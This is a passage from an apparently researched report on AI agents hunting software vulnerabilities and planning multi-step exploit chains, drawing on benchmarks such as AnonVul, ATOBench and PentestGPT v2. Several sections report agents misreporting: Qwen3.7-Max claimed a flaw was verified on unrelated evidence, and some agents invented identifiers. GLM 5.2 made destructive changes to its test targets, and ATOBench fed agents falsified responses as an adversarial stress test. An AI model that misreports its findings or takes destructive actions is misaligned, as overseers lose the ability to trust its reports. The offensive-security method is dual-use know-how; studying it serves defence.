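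Dividing the work by entry point might work better there. In August 2026, PentesterLab, a security training company, described a tool called open-kritt that maps the places where outside requests enter a program and gives each agent one route to follow. The bill page and the print link would then be separate jobs, and each agent would see the whole path from the request to the patient's record. This depends on a complete map, because no agent is sent to the code behind an entry point that the map omits.

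### Reading every file

The simplest approach is to give a model every file. In July, PentesterLab (2026) summarised Eddie Zhang's test of this approach. Zhang knew of an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a web program for managing network addresses. Strix, a more sophisticated autonomous agent, searched for almost 12 hours and used 60 million tokens (the units of text that models process) without finding it. Large commercial models found it inconsistently. A simple harness that gave the files one by one to a model on local hardware found it every time.

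The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *PHPIPAM Authenticated LFI* (2026), traces the case to an article on local AI from Project Black, the security firm that issued the flaw's identifier. According to the record, the flaw lets a user with access to the program's API (the interface for other software) make the server run PHP files from its own disk. Its severity is low, partly because the API is off by default.

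PentesterLab attributes the result to coverage, because almost every model recognised the flaw once it reached the right file. That is plausible, but the file-by-file harness also used 120 million tokens, twice as many as Strix. The test involved only one flaw, which a model could recognise from a single file. A flaw that depends on two distant files might have reversed the result. Still, the harness later found a previously unknown flaw in another program, myVesta, within eight hours, so its success didn't depend on the tester knowing the answer.

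An autonomous agent can also spend its effort on unplanned tasks. PentesterLab describes a bug-hunting system that Joseph Thacker and a colleague spent five months building. At one stage, it used 80% of its tokens trying to log in to websites. After the builders set up a separate computer to keep it logged in, the system began reaching access-control flaws like the one on the dental site.

### Can small models match Mythos?

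When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, critics argued that cheaper models could find the same flaws. Several companies tested this and seemed to get contradictory results. The tests differed mainly in how much of the search the companies left to the model.

The best-known test is in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by Stanislav Fort, founder of AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability detection. The test gave eight small or cheap models a single FreeBSD function in which Mythos Preview had found a flaw, along with an explanation of where the function's data came from. The function copies data from the network into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it fits. All eight models detected the flaw.

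The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of eight models fully worked it out, even with a strong hint in the prompt. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a penetration tester's review of the dispute, notes that the prompt told models to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around, which is the central idea of the bug. Fort acknowledges that these results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous scan. The results also provide little information about false alarms. When Fort later supplied the repaired FreeBSD function, three of the models called it vulnerable in every run.

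Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* left more of the work to the model. The company chose the file, but the model under test divided it into chunks, and a separate agent examined each one. The FreeBSD file was split into 42 chunks, one of which was the flawed function. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found that flaw in all three runs. Opus also found the OpenBSD flaw three times, but GPT-5.4 never did. Both models only partly identified flaws in FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL.

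Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave models the whole file and asked them to find the vulnerability, then repeated the test with only the relevant function. Each model had eight attempts. The table shows how often the three large commercial models described a substantial part of the flaw. For OpenBSD, this means describing at least two of the flaw's three parts. For FreeBSD, it means naming the right function as the main finding and explaining how a length calculation contributes.

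| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The measure is strict in places. Gemini recognised the general nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all eight function-only attempts, and Opus mentioned the right function in seven of its eight whole-file attempts, though not as its main finding. On OpenBSD, Opus identified all three parts of the flaw only once, even when given the function.

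The same model, Opus 4.6, failed on the OpenBSD file in all eight of Semgrep's runs and succeeded in all three of Vidoc's. Vidoc's agents could consult the rest of the repository, and the two companies graded answers differently, so the results aren't directly comparable. But Semgrep's own results also improved sharply when it narrowed the code given to the model, which suggests that splitting the file explains much of the difference. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* reports a similar result with Gemma 4, a small open model. One broad prompt gave incomplete results, while six narrow tasks that named the files and supplied search commands gave specific findings.

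A model can sometimes find a flaw when given a whole file. In the follow-up *System Over Model*, Fort used a scanner that first has a model write a security briefing on the file, then asks it to look for bugs with prompts tuned to memory errors. With this help, GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs on the full 1,653-line file.

Fort then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, without ranking the files. The scanner used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of reports passed the automatic checks, and reviewers took the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. Several were real, including a memory error about 26 years old. All the work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100. This is much better evidence than the first test, because nobody told the model where the new bugs were. But Fort doesn't claim to have rediscovered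 the OpenBSD flaw, and expects the scanner to miss most of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had found.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

A recognition test measures whether a model can identify what is wrong with a passage of code that someone else chose. To find a flaw in a codebase, the model or its harness must also choose the passage, suspect a flaw without a hint, and pick out the correct report from the mistaken ones.

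False alarms are easy to overlook in a small test. A model that flags every flawed file but also 1% of sound ones looks nearly perfect when tested on one flawed file and one repaired file. Across 35,000 files, it produces about 350 false alarms, and someone has to separate them from the few real flaws.

An outside test of Fort's scanner, clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, ran into this problem. It used Gemma 4 31B to scan about 50 FreeBSD files. The tester read all 30 reports that passed the scanner's checks. Only one described a real defect, and it wasn't the flaw Mythos Preview had found. The model found that flaw when the tester scanned the file again, so ability wasn't the main obstacle. An extra stage that checked whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw reduced the 30 reports to five.

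This evidence suggests that small models can recognise many simple memory errors, and that reading all the code cheaply can turn up real bugs that other searches missed, but it doesn't show that small models match Mythos Preview on subtle flaws. It's also unclear how large Mythos Preview's lead is. Epoch AI judged the model a clear advance in building exploits but couldn't tell how much better it was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, since Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits. A fair comparison would give each system the same unfamiliar codebase, the same budget and no hints, then count the confirmed flaws. It would help if an outside group ran it, because the companies on every side of this dispute sell AI models or security products.

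Newer models may need less guidance within each task. In August, PentesterLab reported that Winfunc had found six vulnerabilities in the web server NGINX with two open models, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2. It also reported that Winfunc was removing detailed instructions from its harness because the models no longer needed them, though deciding where to look was among the parts that still mattered.

### When to stop

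Many searches stop when they run out of time or money. AFuzz warns each agent when it has used 50%, 80% and 90% of a six-hour allowance, and ends the run after 12 hours. Park and Yun added these limits partly because agents sometimes got stuck repeating themselves after compaction removed details from their conversations.

A fixed budget forces a choice between studying a few parts of the code closely and covering more of it. In one AFuzz experiment, a team of four specialised agents found nine bugs from 100 seeds for $2,846, while a single agent doing all the steps found eight for $1,189. With about $1,000 each, the team got through only 39 seeds and found three bugs, while the single agent got through 82 and found eight. Each set-up ran only once, so the exact numbers could easily change, but the single agent's lower cost per seed let it reach more seeds on the same budget.

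Another common rule is to stop when extra effort no longer finds anything new. Team Atlanta's experiment shows how this can mislead, because a tool may reach its own limit while many vulnerabilities remain. The researchers ran the fuzzer Jazzer on their 54 vulnerabilities with three processor cores for 12 hours, then with 50 cores for 24 hours. It exploited eight both times, and half of the targets had reached 95% of their final code coverage within 15 minutes. Gondar went on to exploit 35 of the 46 vulnerabilities that Jazzer had missed.

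The same doubt applies when a new AI model finds little in well-tested code. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, wrote on daniel.haxx.se (2026) that new bugs were slowly getting harder to find as developers fixed the earlier ones. Mythos Preview found just one low-severity vulnerability in curl, according to Epoch AI. That could mean that few flaws remain, or that neither the model nor earlier tools can find the remaining ones.

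### Stopping too early in a file with many flaws

An agent may also stop searching because it judges that it has done enough. Thacker's system initially tested a few things, accepted the first plausible explanation and moved on. Adding instructions didn't solve this, so its builders added loops that forced the system to keep investigating.

Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, measured how well models list every flaw in a file. They had a model insert one, three, five or nine types of vulnerability into real source files, with 1,000 files for each number of types in each of four programming languages. They then asked five models to pick out all the types present from a list of 25. The table gives recall for C.

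| Model | 1 flaw | 3 flaws | 5 flaws | 9 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 62% | 54% | 46% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 95% | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91% | 55% | 44% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 53% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 24% | 21% | 15% |

The models kept searching after they found the first flaw. In files with nine flaws, Llama found about four on average, more than it found in files with fewer flaws. But it gave a complete and correct list for only 5% of the nine-flaw files. If each flaw had been as easy to find as a lone flaw, and independent of the others, Llama would have found all nine in about 60% of files (0.944⁹).

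The results for C++ and JavaScript were broadly similar. In Python, Llama's recall rose from 51% with one flaw to 59% with nine. (Mistral's Python figures are identical to its C figures to the last digit, so one set is probably a copying error.)

Part of the decline may come from how the researchers made the files. Their published method describes no check that the model inserted every flaw they asked for. If it inserted a single flaw reliably but skipped some when asked for nine, the missing flaws would count as detection failures. The models searching for flaws also raised almost no false alarms in most of the tests, which is hard to reconcile with the many false alarms in other experiments and suggests that the task was quite artificial.

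All five models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. The closest recent evidence is the single audit described earlier, in which GPT-5.6-terra missed half of the planted defects in files it had read in full.

The design of a harness can make a search more or less likely to miss further flaws in a file. Anthropic prompted Mythos Preview to find a single vulnerability, so with one agent per file, the search could easily find only one of several flaws in a file. In AFuzz, the investigating agent has instructions to continue until it has looked for several independent problems. Cloudflare's harness sends thinly covered areas back for another search, but a file that an agent has read in full may not look thinly covered, even if it still contains flaws.

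## How early observations steer a single run

An agent's findings in a file also depend on what it has already seen. At each step, the model works from its *context*, which consists of its instructions, the code it has read, the commands it has run and their results. An early clue stays in the context and can influence every later choice, at least until compaction removes it.

Suppose an agent starts on the dental site's login page, and some odd input produces a database error. The error suggests that the site puts visitors' text into database queries without cleaning it, so the agent tests this idea on the login form, then on the contact form and the appointment search. To learn who can open which bill, it would have to log in as one patient and request another's bill, and nothing in its context suggests doing that. It may reach a correct conclusion about database queries but learn nothing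 about the missing ownership check. A verdict supplied in the prompt can also bias a model, but here the agent's first idea determined which evidence it collected, even though all of that evidence may be accurate.

Failed attempts that stay in the context may also make later errors more likely. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models a task as a series of T tool calls that must all succeed. If each call fails with probability ε, the task succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ. The model assumes that ε is higher after a failed attempt. With ten calls, raising ε from 5% to 10% cuts the chance of success from about 60% to 35%. But because the higher error rate is an assumption, the model isn't evidence that failures raise it in a real search.

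### An urn as an analogy

A Pólya urn shows how an early accident can have lasting effects. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. On each turn, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. The colour drawn first has a 75% chance of being in the majority in the long run.

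After 100 draws, every number of red draws from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The chance of a fairly even split, with 40 to 60 reds, is therefore only about 21%, compared with about 96% for 40 to 60 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. Late draws have little effect because adding one ball to a hundred hardly changes the mixture.

If drawing a red ball stands for testing database queries and drawing a blue one for testing permissions, each database test makes another more likely. The analogy is limited because agents don't choose their tests at random. A failed test can count against the idea behind it, whereas drawing a red ball always makes red more likely. An agent can also abandon a line of work completely.

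*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026), a study from outside security, ran an older model, Llama-3.1-70B, ten times on each of 100 questions that required looking up documents. Runs on the same question varied less in length when they had retrieved more similar text (a correlation of −0.63). This fits the idea that what an agent reads shapes what it does next, although an easy question could also make both the retrieved text and the run lengths more similar. Agreement between runs was a poor sign that they were right. On 21 of the 94 questions analysed, most of the runs gave the same wrong answer.

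Different models may also start in different places. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models, all now old, 100 times each against the same practice machine. GPT-4o-mini attacked the file server first in 82% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started with the web services. Erdem doesn't try to explain the difference. The harness prompted models to move on when they stalled, so the first target probably mattered less than it would in an unassisted run.

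### AnonVul and hidden business rules

AnonVul, a Johns Hopkins University benchmark introduced in *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tests vulnerability search more directly. It is built from 132 real business-logic flaws. Such flaws break a rule specific to one application, as the dental site's missing ownership check does. One let an ordinary user of the log-management program Graylog create an access token for an administrator's account, because the program checked whether the user was allowed to create tokens but not whose account the token was for.

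All the flaws were already public, so a model might have memorised them. The researchers therefore disguised each program by removing its name, version number and recognisable web addresses, but kept its roles, permissions and workflows. They then replayed a known attack to confirm that it still worked on the disguised program and failed on the patched one.

Six agent systems each made one attempt at every flaw in two settings. In the black-box setting, the agent could only use the running application, with whatever access the task allowed. In the source-access setting, it could also read a copy of the code. Each attempt had a limit of 20 minutes and $5.

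An oracle checked each attempt against success conditions that the agents could not see. Monitoring code inside the application recorded effects such as changes to stored data and protected content in responses. A verifier then checked whether the recorded event broke the specific rule being tested. In Graylog, an attempt succeeded only if the application issued a real token for an account other than the caller's. Yang and colleagues reviewed the record of every attempt and found no wrong verdicts.

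| Model | Black-box | With source | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.70% | 26.52% | 23.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.91% | 21.21% | 18.56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.36% | 25.00% | 18.18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.64% | 21.21% | 17.42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.55% | 6.82% | 5.68% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.52% | 7.58% | 4.55% |

Stronger models have appeared since. Together, the six systems found 63 of the 132 flaws, and 43 of those were found by at least two systems. A run succeeds only if it finds the target flaw, which is much harder than finding any flaw. In one run on Gitea, a program for hosting code, GPT-5.4 reported four real defects but failed because none was the target.

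### What a product's name changes

On a real target, the product's name is often one of the first things an agent sees. To measure its effect, Yang and colleagues restored the names and version numbers for 20 flaws, chosen to include both earlier successes and failures. Agents then found the flaw in 98 of 240 attempts (40.83%), up from 51 of 240 (21.25%). On the file-sharing program Copyparty, successes rose from two of 12 attempts to all 12. In one of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled a Copyparty search feature before it found the flaw.

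The name also misled some runs. Although 64 attempts went from failure to success, 17 went from success to failure. On Gitea, the target flaw was a missing check on who could open an unpublished release. Kimi K2.6 recalled several old Gitea vulnerabilities and spent its run looking for those instead.

Chance probably explains some of the 17 losses, because each comparison involves just one run with the name and one without. In an appendix on what they call search-path sensitivity, Yang and colleagues report repeating 20 attempts with the same model and settings. Five of the ten successes became failures, while all ten failures stayed failures. They deliberately included the five reversals in this group, so the results don't show that half of all successes would disappear on a second try. The appendix also doesn't establish why those runs went differently.

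The overall gain is harder to attribute to chance. Even without Copyparty, which supplied ten of the 47 additional successes, the name helped considerably.

### Where the failed runs went wrong

Yang and colleagues put each of the 1,353 failed attempts from the main experiment into one of five classes.

| Class | Share | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy inference | 34.59% | The agent did not work out which rule the application should enforce | On Gitea, GPT-5.4 never identified that the release was unpublished |
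| Process control | 24.24% | The agent did not carry out or sustain a useful test | On the online-shop program Spree, GLM 5.2 spent 106 tool calls asking for order numbers it had made up |
| Wrong direction | 22.25% | The agent misunderstood the interface or pursued another issue | On the teaching platform Moodle, GPT-5.4 looked into exposed installation files instead of access to another group's data |
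| Self-assessment | 14.41% | The agent misjudged a result | On UnoPim, which manages product data, MiniMax M2.5 took a success code as proof of a breach, though the page said "401 Unauthorized" |
| Evidence handling | 4.51% | The agent saw decisive evidence but did not use it | In the automation tool n8n, Kimi K2.6 saw that the code for stopping a job ignored who owned it, but never tested this |

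The systems failed in different ways. Policy inference accounted for 59.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's failures, wrong direction for 50.9% of GPT-5.4's, and process control for 55.8% of Kimi K2.6's.

Process control and wrong direction together make up about 46% of the failures, and they include most of the runs that seem to keep reinforcing an early choice. This figure doesn't measure how often an early clue caused a failure, because the researchers gave each run a single class afterwards, based on what it did, and some of these runs may have had poor ideas throughout.

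One assumption can still use up a whole run. On ZITADEL, a program that manages logins, GLM 5.2 assumed that the interface followed REST, a common style for web services, and spent more than 275 turns varying REST requests. GPT-5.4 read the code that the site sends to browsers and found that the relevant operation used a different interface. It also failed, but it came much closer to testing the right rule. On Liferay, a platform for building websites, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent 50 of its 72 calls guessing page addresses, although an earlier response contained a useful clue.

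With the product names restored, policy inference fell to 4.9% of the 142 attempts that still failed, while process control rose to 47.9% and wrong direction to 33.8%. Knowing the product may help an agent work out the rule without helping it carry out the test. But these attempts cover only 20 flaws, and the researchers assigned some poorly documented failures to process control by default.

### Tests that ruin later tests

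An early action can also change the program being tested. GLM 5.2 did this on Temporal, which runs long automated tasks in separate work areas called namespaces. It marked two namespaces as deleted, including the only one that could be used to test for the target flaw. Later requests to that namespace failed, so the run could no longer reach the flaw.

The same model made a similar mistake on Better Auth, a login library. The agent was testing whether one user could delete another user's passkey, a stored login credential. It first deleted the passkey as its owner, then tried to delete it as someone else. The passkey was already gone, so the second request could not show whether the deletion would have been allowed. An agent could also mistake a failure at that point for a refusal and count it as evidence that the permission check works.

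Clearing the agent's context would not fix either case, because the damage is in the target. A harness can restore a saved copy of the target between tests, which is easy in a sandbox but often impractical on a live system. Alternatively, the agent can leave destructive actions until last. On the dental site, for example, a tester should check whether Ana can cancel Ben's appointment before cancelling it as Ben.

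### When the target gives misleading evidence

In these examples, the target's responses were genuine. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some responses are false. They placed a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between five models and Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable online shop used for practice. The proxy let each request reach the shop but altered selected responses, so the vulnerabilities stayed in place and only the evidence for them changed.

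The experiment had 225 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same model, task and budget, but one received real responses and the other received altered ones. A run counted as a success only if it obtained real evidence of the flaw and reported the flaw based on that evidence.

| What the proxy hid | Altered responses | Success with real responses | Success with altered responses |
|---|---|---|---|
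| SQL injection, where a visitor's input changes a database query | Every response that matched its rule | 44.0% | 0% |
| A scrambled copy of the password (a hash) inside a login token | The first one only | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| One customer's access to another's shopping basket | The first two | 45.3% | 40.0% |

For SQL injection, the false evidence continued throughout the run. The agents took a median of 14 extra actions, nine of them repeats, but none recovered the proof. Nineteen of the 75 runs tried a different kind of input, another page or an independent check, and those failed too. In a separate test with twice the time limit, Kimi K2.6 reported the product-search flaw in 15 of 18 pairs of runs when it received real responses, and in none when the responses were altered.

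The agents kept seeing the same false answer, so they could reasonably have concluded that the flaw was absent. This result therefore doesn't show that they clung to a first impression. Another route to the proof existed, but it required a form of request that the proxy's rule didn't match.

The token and basket tests better measure the effect of an early false clue, because the real evidence returned after one or two responses. Many runs recovered. In one run of the basket test, Qwen3.7-Max asked for another customer's basket, was shown its own, and considered that this "might actually be a protection mechanism". It then requested a third customer's basket, received it, and correctly reported the flaw. The drop in the basket test from 34 successes to 30 could easily be chance. The token test showed a clearer effect, with GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max accounting for 15 of the 19 lost successes.

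All the agents had instructions to treat responses from the target as untrusted and to check findings against a baseline. Agents without such instructions might do worse. The instructions didn't prevent every false claim. In one SQL injection run with altered responses, Qwen3.7-Max made 85 requests, 22 more than in the matching normal run, and still reported the flaw as verified based on an unrelated result.

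### Whether more time helps

Yang and colleagues tested larger budgets on ten AnonVul flaws that all six systems had missed. They allowed 60 minutes and $50 per attempt and added two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Of the 160 scheduled attempts, eight succeeded and 131 failed. The model providers' safeguards blocked the other 21, including all 20 by GPT-6 Astra.

Five of the eight successful runs finished within the original 20 minutes and $5, so at most three needed the larger budget. Four of the eight came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not in the main experiment. A stronger model or another attempt therefore seems to have helped at least as much as extra time.

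Some of the longer runs spent their extra time on the same kinds of ideas. On Grav, a program for building websites, GPT-5.6 Sol spent the full hour and $27.62 on ideas about password resets, login sessions and two-factor authentication, and missed the target flaw. On the wiki program XWiki, Kimi K2.6 made 138 tool calls while cycling through guesses about past vulnerabilities, some with invented identifiers.

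But these flaws were chosen because every system had failed on them, and time can matter much more elsewhere. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), agents had to find a vulnerability in an open-source project, make it crash the program and write a fix. With no cost limit, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13.9% of tasks in 30 minutes, 23.2% in 60 and 34.1% in 90. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 9.6% to 10.6% in the first hour and then stopped improving. Newer models have overtaken both. Any vulnerability that crashed the program counted, so an agent that left one unproductive area could succeed in another, whereas an AnonVul agent had to find one particular broken rule. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also found that a larger budget helped, but unevenly, on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

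An average success rate can obscure the fact that some runs will fail even with more time. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, gave small Qwen models descriptions of known flaws and asked for a file that would trigger each one. Of the 340 runs that submitted a file, 48.5% succeeded with the first. After one failure, 14.8% succeeded with the second, and from the third onwards the chance was about 3% per file. Part of this decline occurs because easy tasks are solved early, which leaves harder ones for later attempts.

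If every remaining run had a 3% chance on each try, independent of earlier tries, 100 more tries would rescue about 95% of them. If instead half the runs had a 6% chance and the other half had none, the average would still start at 3%, but 100 more tries would rescue only about half.

The records suggest that some runs could not succeed unless they changed their approach. On the image program GraphicsMagick, one run submitted 243 different files, all with the same wrong first byte. The program rejected every file before reaching the vulnerable code, and its response did not indicate why. None of the 13 runs that kept this error succeeded, compared with 12 of the 16 that had the right byte from the start.

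### How runs recover

Another GraphicsMagick run made the same mistake in 27 files. It then examined its output byte by byte, found the error and succeeded with the 28th. Across all tasks, 55 of the 175 runs whose first file failed went on to succeed.

Larger models can recover too. In the GhostScript search described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded by turning to the project's change history after two other approaches had failed. Carlini and colleagues describe a second case in OpenSC, a program for smart cards. Fuzzing and manual analysis failed there as well, so the agent searched the code for functions that often cause memory errors. It found a place where the code joined several pieces of text without properly checking their total length. Earlier fuzzers had rarely reached that line because many conditions had to be met first. Anthropic chose these cases to demonstrate its model and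 doesn't report how many other runs stayed stuck, so the cases show that recovery is possible but not how common it is.

In each of these recoveries, the agent turned to a different kind of evidence, such as the history of changes or the contents of its own file. In the runs that stayed stuck, the agent mostly repeated one kind of test with new values. Partial recovery may not be enough. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of general agent tasks, found that in runs with errors, the agent completed the task 60.0% of the time if it recovered from all of them, 18.0% if it recovered from some, and 20.6% if it recovered from none. Harder tasks may partly explain the gap, since they can make both recovery and completion less likely.

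A harness could force the agent to change direction. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) proposes a limit on repeated effort, after which the agent must try another approach, but leaves the idea for future work. *CyberGym-E2E* tested restarting failed runs in a new context, with a summary of the failed attempt and feedback on why it had failed. This raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 34.1% to 41.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 10.6% to 15.4%. The comparison did not include a second run without the summary and feedback, so some or all of the gain may have come from trying again.

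## How agents search for exploit chains of several steps

Changing direction is harder in an attack with several steps, because an agent may take many more actions to find out that an early choice was wrong. The agent also has far more routes to choose from. The chains it finds therefore depend heavily on its planner, the part of the system that decides what to try next.

### A chain as a path through a graph

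A planner can represent an attack as a graph of points joined by arrows. Each point is a *state*, which here means what the attacker knows and controls, rather than the contents of a program's memory. Each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. An exploit chain is a path from the starting state to the attacker's goal.

On the dental site, the attacker starts with a patient's account. Other people's bills reveal the manager's staff number, and in this new state the attacker can reset the manager's password and get into the manager's account. The reset fails from the starting state, so an agent that tries it too early may wrongly conclude that the page is secure.

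If every state offers b possible actions, there are bᵈ sequences of d actions. Ten possible actions at each of five steps give 100,000 sequences, most of which don't produce a working exploit. Harmless actions also add to the total. *Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes chains that combine vulnerabilities with configuration mistakes and ordinary events, such as a scheduled backup.

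A run can also start on the right chain but fail to finish it. If a chain has five necessary steps and a run completes each with probability 0.7, independently of the others, it completes the whole chain only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168). Real steps are rarely independent. If runs that complete one step tend to complete the others too, the success rate could be higher, up to 70%.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average but finished the attack in only three of ten attempts, which means the seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps. If the steps were independent and equally hard, an agent would need about a 96% chance of success at each one to finish 30% of the time. AISI reported that a newer version of the model later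 finished the attack in six of ten attempts.

### Depth-first, breadth-first and tree search

Depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes, then backs up to the last choice and tries another. On the dental site, it might spend the whole budget on the login page. Breadth-first search tries every action from the starting state, then every action from each state it has reached, and so on. It finds the shortest chains first, but the budget may run out before it reaches the longer ones.

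Trying every possible sequence of actions is rarely practical on real machines. In *AEGIS* (2026), a system that builds attack paths for cyber-defence exercises, each action takes 10 to 20 minutes. With ten choices at each step, trying every sequence of up to five actions would take at least 111,110 actions, or more than two years if they ran one after another at ten minutes each.

Tree search records the paths tried so far as a branching tree and uses a rule to choose which branch to extend next, so it can leave a branch and return to it later. In one version, Monte Carlo tree search, the program picks a promising state, adds an action, plays out a random continuation, and uses the result to update the scores of the earlier states on that path. These continuations can take a lot of computation. *GLIDE* (2026) notes that some recent systems replace them with an estimate of how good a state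 is.

### Why agents get stuck on long attacks

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, examined 200 failed attempts by five automated penetration-testing systems, 40 from each. They attributed 42% of the failures to missing tools, faulty commands or gaps in knowledge. In the other 58%, they found that the agent had adequate tools and had already used them successfully, but planned poorly or lost track of the attack.

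| Planning or tracking failure | Share of the 200 attempts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | 18% | The agent lost information it had found earlier, such as a password |
| Premature commitment | 16% | The agent pursued one path without looking around enough, and missed easier ones |
| Poor balance between exploring and acting | 12% | The agent kept gathering information and never attacked |
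| Broken chain | 12% | The agent completed separate stages but did not connect them |

Planning matters more in longer attacks. On web challenges that took one to three steps, better tools resolved 68% of the failures. On GOAD, a practice Windows network where attacks took five to ten steps, 79% of the failures remained whatever tools the agent had.

Premature commitment resembles the "wrong direction" failures in AnonVul. Deng and colleagues think agents commit too early because they can't tell whether a path needs 3 more steps or 30. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) cites similar behaviour in earlier tests on Windows networks, where models went "down rabbit holes" because they lacked a global view.

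Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT v2, which estimates the difficulty of each path as it goes. They compared it with the original PentestGPT on 13 practice machines. The original explored an average of 3.2 branches per machine and went 12.4 steps along a branch before changing course. The new version explored 7.8 branches and changed course after 5.1 steps. It also made 2.6 successful changes of course per machine, compared with 0.4 for the original.

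On a machine called Falafel, PentestGPT v2 and an older system both obtained scrambled passwords. The older system tried to crack them 47 times and got no further. PentestGPT v2 stopped trying after repeated failures, looked for other ways past the login, and found one in its reference material. The planner prompted the change, but the agent also needed the right document, which the older system didn't have, so the comparison doesn't isolate the planner's effect.

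### How PentestGPT v2 chooses a branch

PentestGPT v2 gives each branch a score and works on the one with the highest:

UCB(n) = promise + c√(ln N / Nₙ) − λ·difficulty

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", and n is the branch. *Promise* is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the branch is to lead to a successful attack. N is the number of actions taken in the whole search, Nₙ is the number taken on this branch, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant c sets how strongly the rule favours little-explored branches. *Difficulty* is also an estimate from 0 to 1, and λ sets how heavily it counts against a branch.

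*SYMPHONY* (2026) sets out the usual rule for Monte Carlo tree search. The rule uses the average result of earlier attempts in place of promise and has no difficulty term.

Suppose an agent has taken 20 actions on the dental site, 12 of them on the login page, three on other people's bills and five elsewhere. It gives the login branch a promise of 0.6 and a difficulty of 0.7, and the bill branch a promise of 0.4 and a difficulty of 0.5. With the system's settings, c = √2 and λ = 0.5, the scores are:

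- login: 0.6 + √2 × √(ln 20 / 12) − 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.96
- bills: 0.4 + √2 × √(ln 20 / 3) − 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1.56

The agent explores the bill branch next. Without the middle term, the login branch would score 0.25 and the bill branch 0.15, so the bill branch leads only because the agent has explored it less. If the estimates stayed the same, the bill branch would get seven more actions before the login branch overtook it.

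The estimates change after every action. The new promise is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the result, which counts as 1 for a success, 0.5 for a partial success and 0.1 for a failure. One failure would reduce the login branch's promise from 0.6 to 0.45.

Difficulty combines four measurements:

difficulty = 0.3 × steps remaining + 0.3 × (1 − evidence) + 0.2 × context used + 0.2 × (1 − success rate)

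The model guesses how many steps remain on each branch, and the system rescales the guesses from 0 for the shortest branch to 1 for the longest. In a pilot study, the guesses were off by 4.2 steps on average but ranked the branches fairly well. *Evidence* runs from 0.3 for speculation to 1 for something the agent has confirmed, such as a working password. *Context used* is the share of the model's context window already filled. The agent gathers more information when the difficulty score is high and attacks when it is low.

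More backtracking doesn't always help. Deng and colleagues tuned the system on 30 recorded attempts at other machines. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of subtasks completed from 68.4% to 73.8%. At λ = 1 the agent backtracked even more, but the share fell to 69.8%.

### Pruning and reopening

A planner can also *prune* a branch, or remove it from the search. PentestGPT v2 does this when a branch's difficulty is still above 0.8 after three attempts. Other systems use simpler rules. One system described in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) sets a time limit for each path and tries to detect dead ends.

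The search can't find any chain that runs through a pruned branch unless the planner reopens that branch. If there are ten choices at each of five steps, pruning one choice at the first step removes 10,000 of the 100,000 possible sequences, while pruning one state before the last step removes only ten.

PentestGPT v2 reopens a branch if it later finds login credentials that might make the branch work. This would help with many chains, but perhaps not with the one on the dental site. Suppose the agent prunes the password-reset page because it doesn't have the manager's staff number, then finds the number on a bill. A staff number isn't a password or a username, so the system might not reopen the branch, and it would then miss the chain despite having found both flaws.

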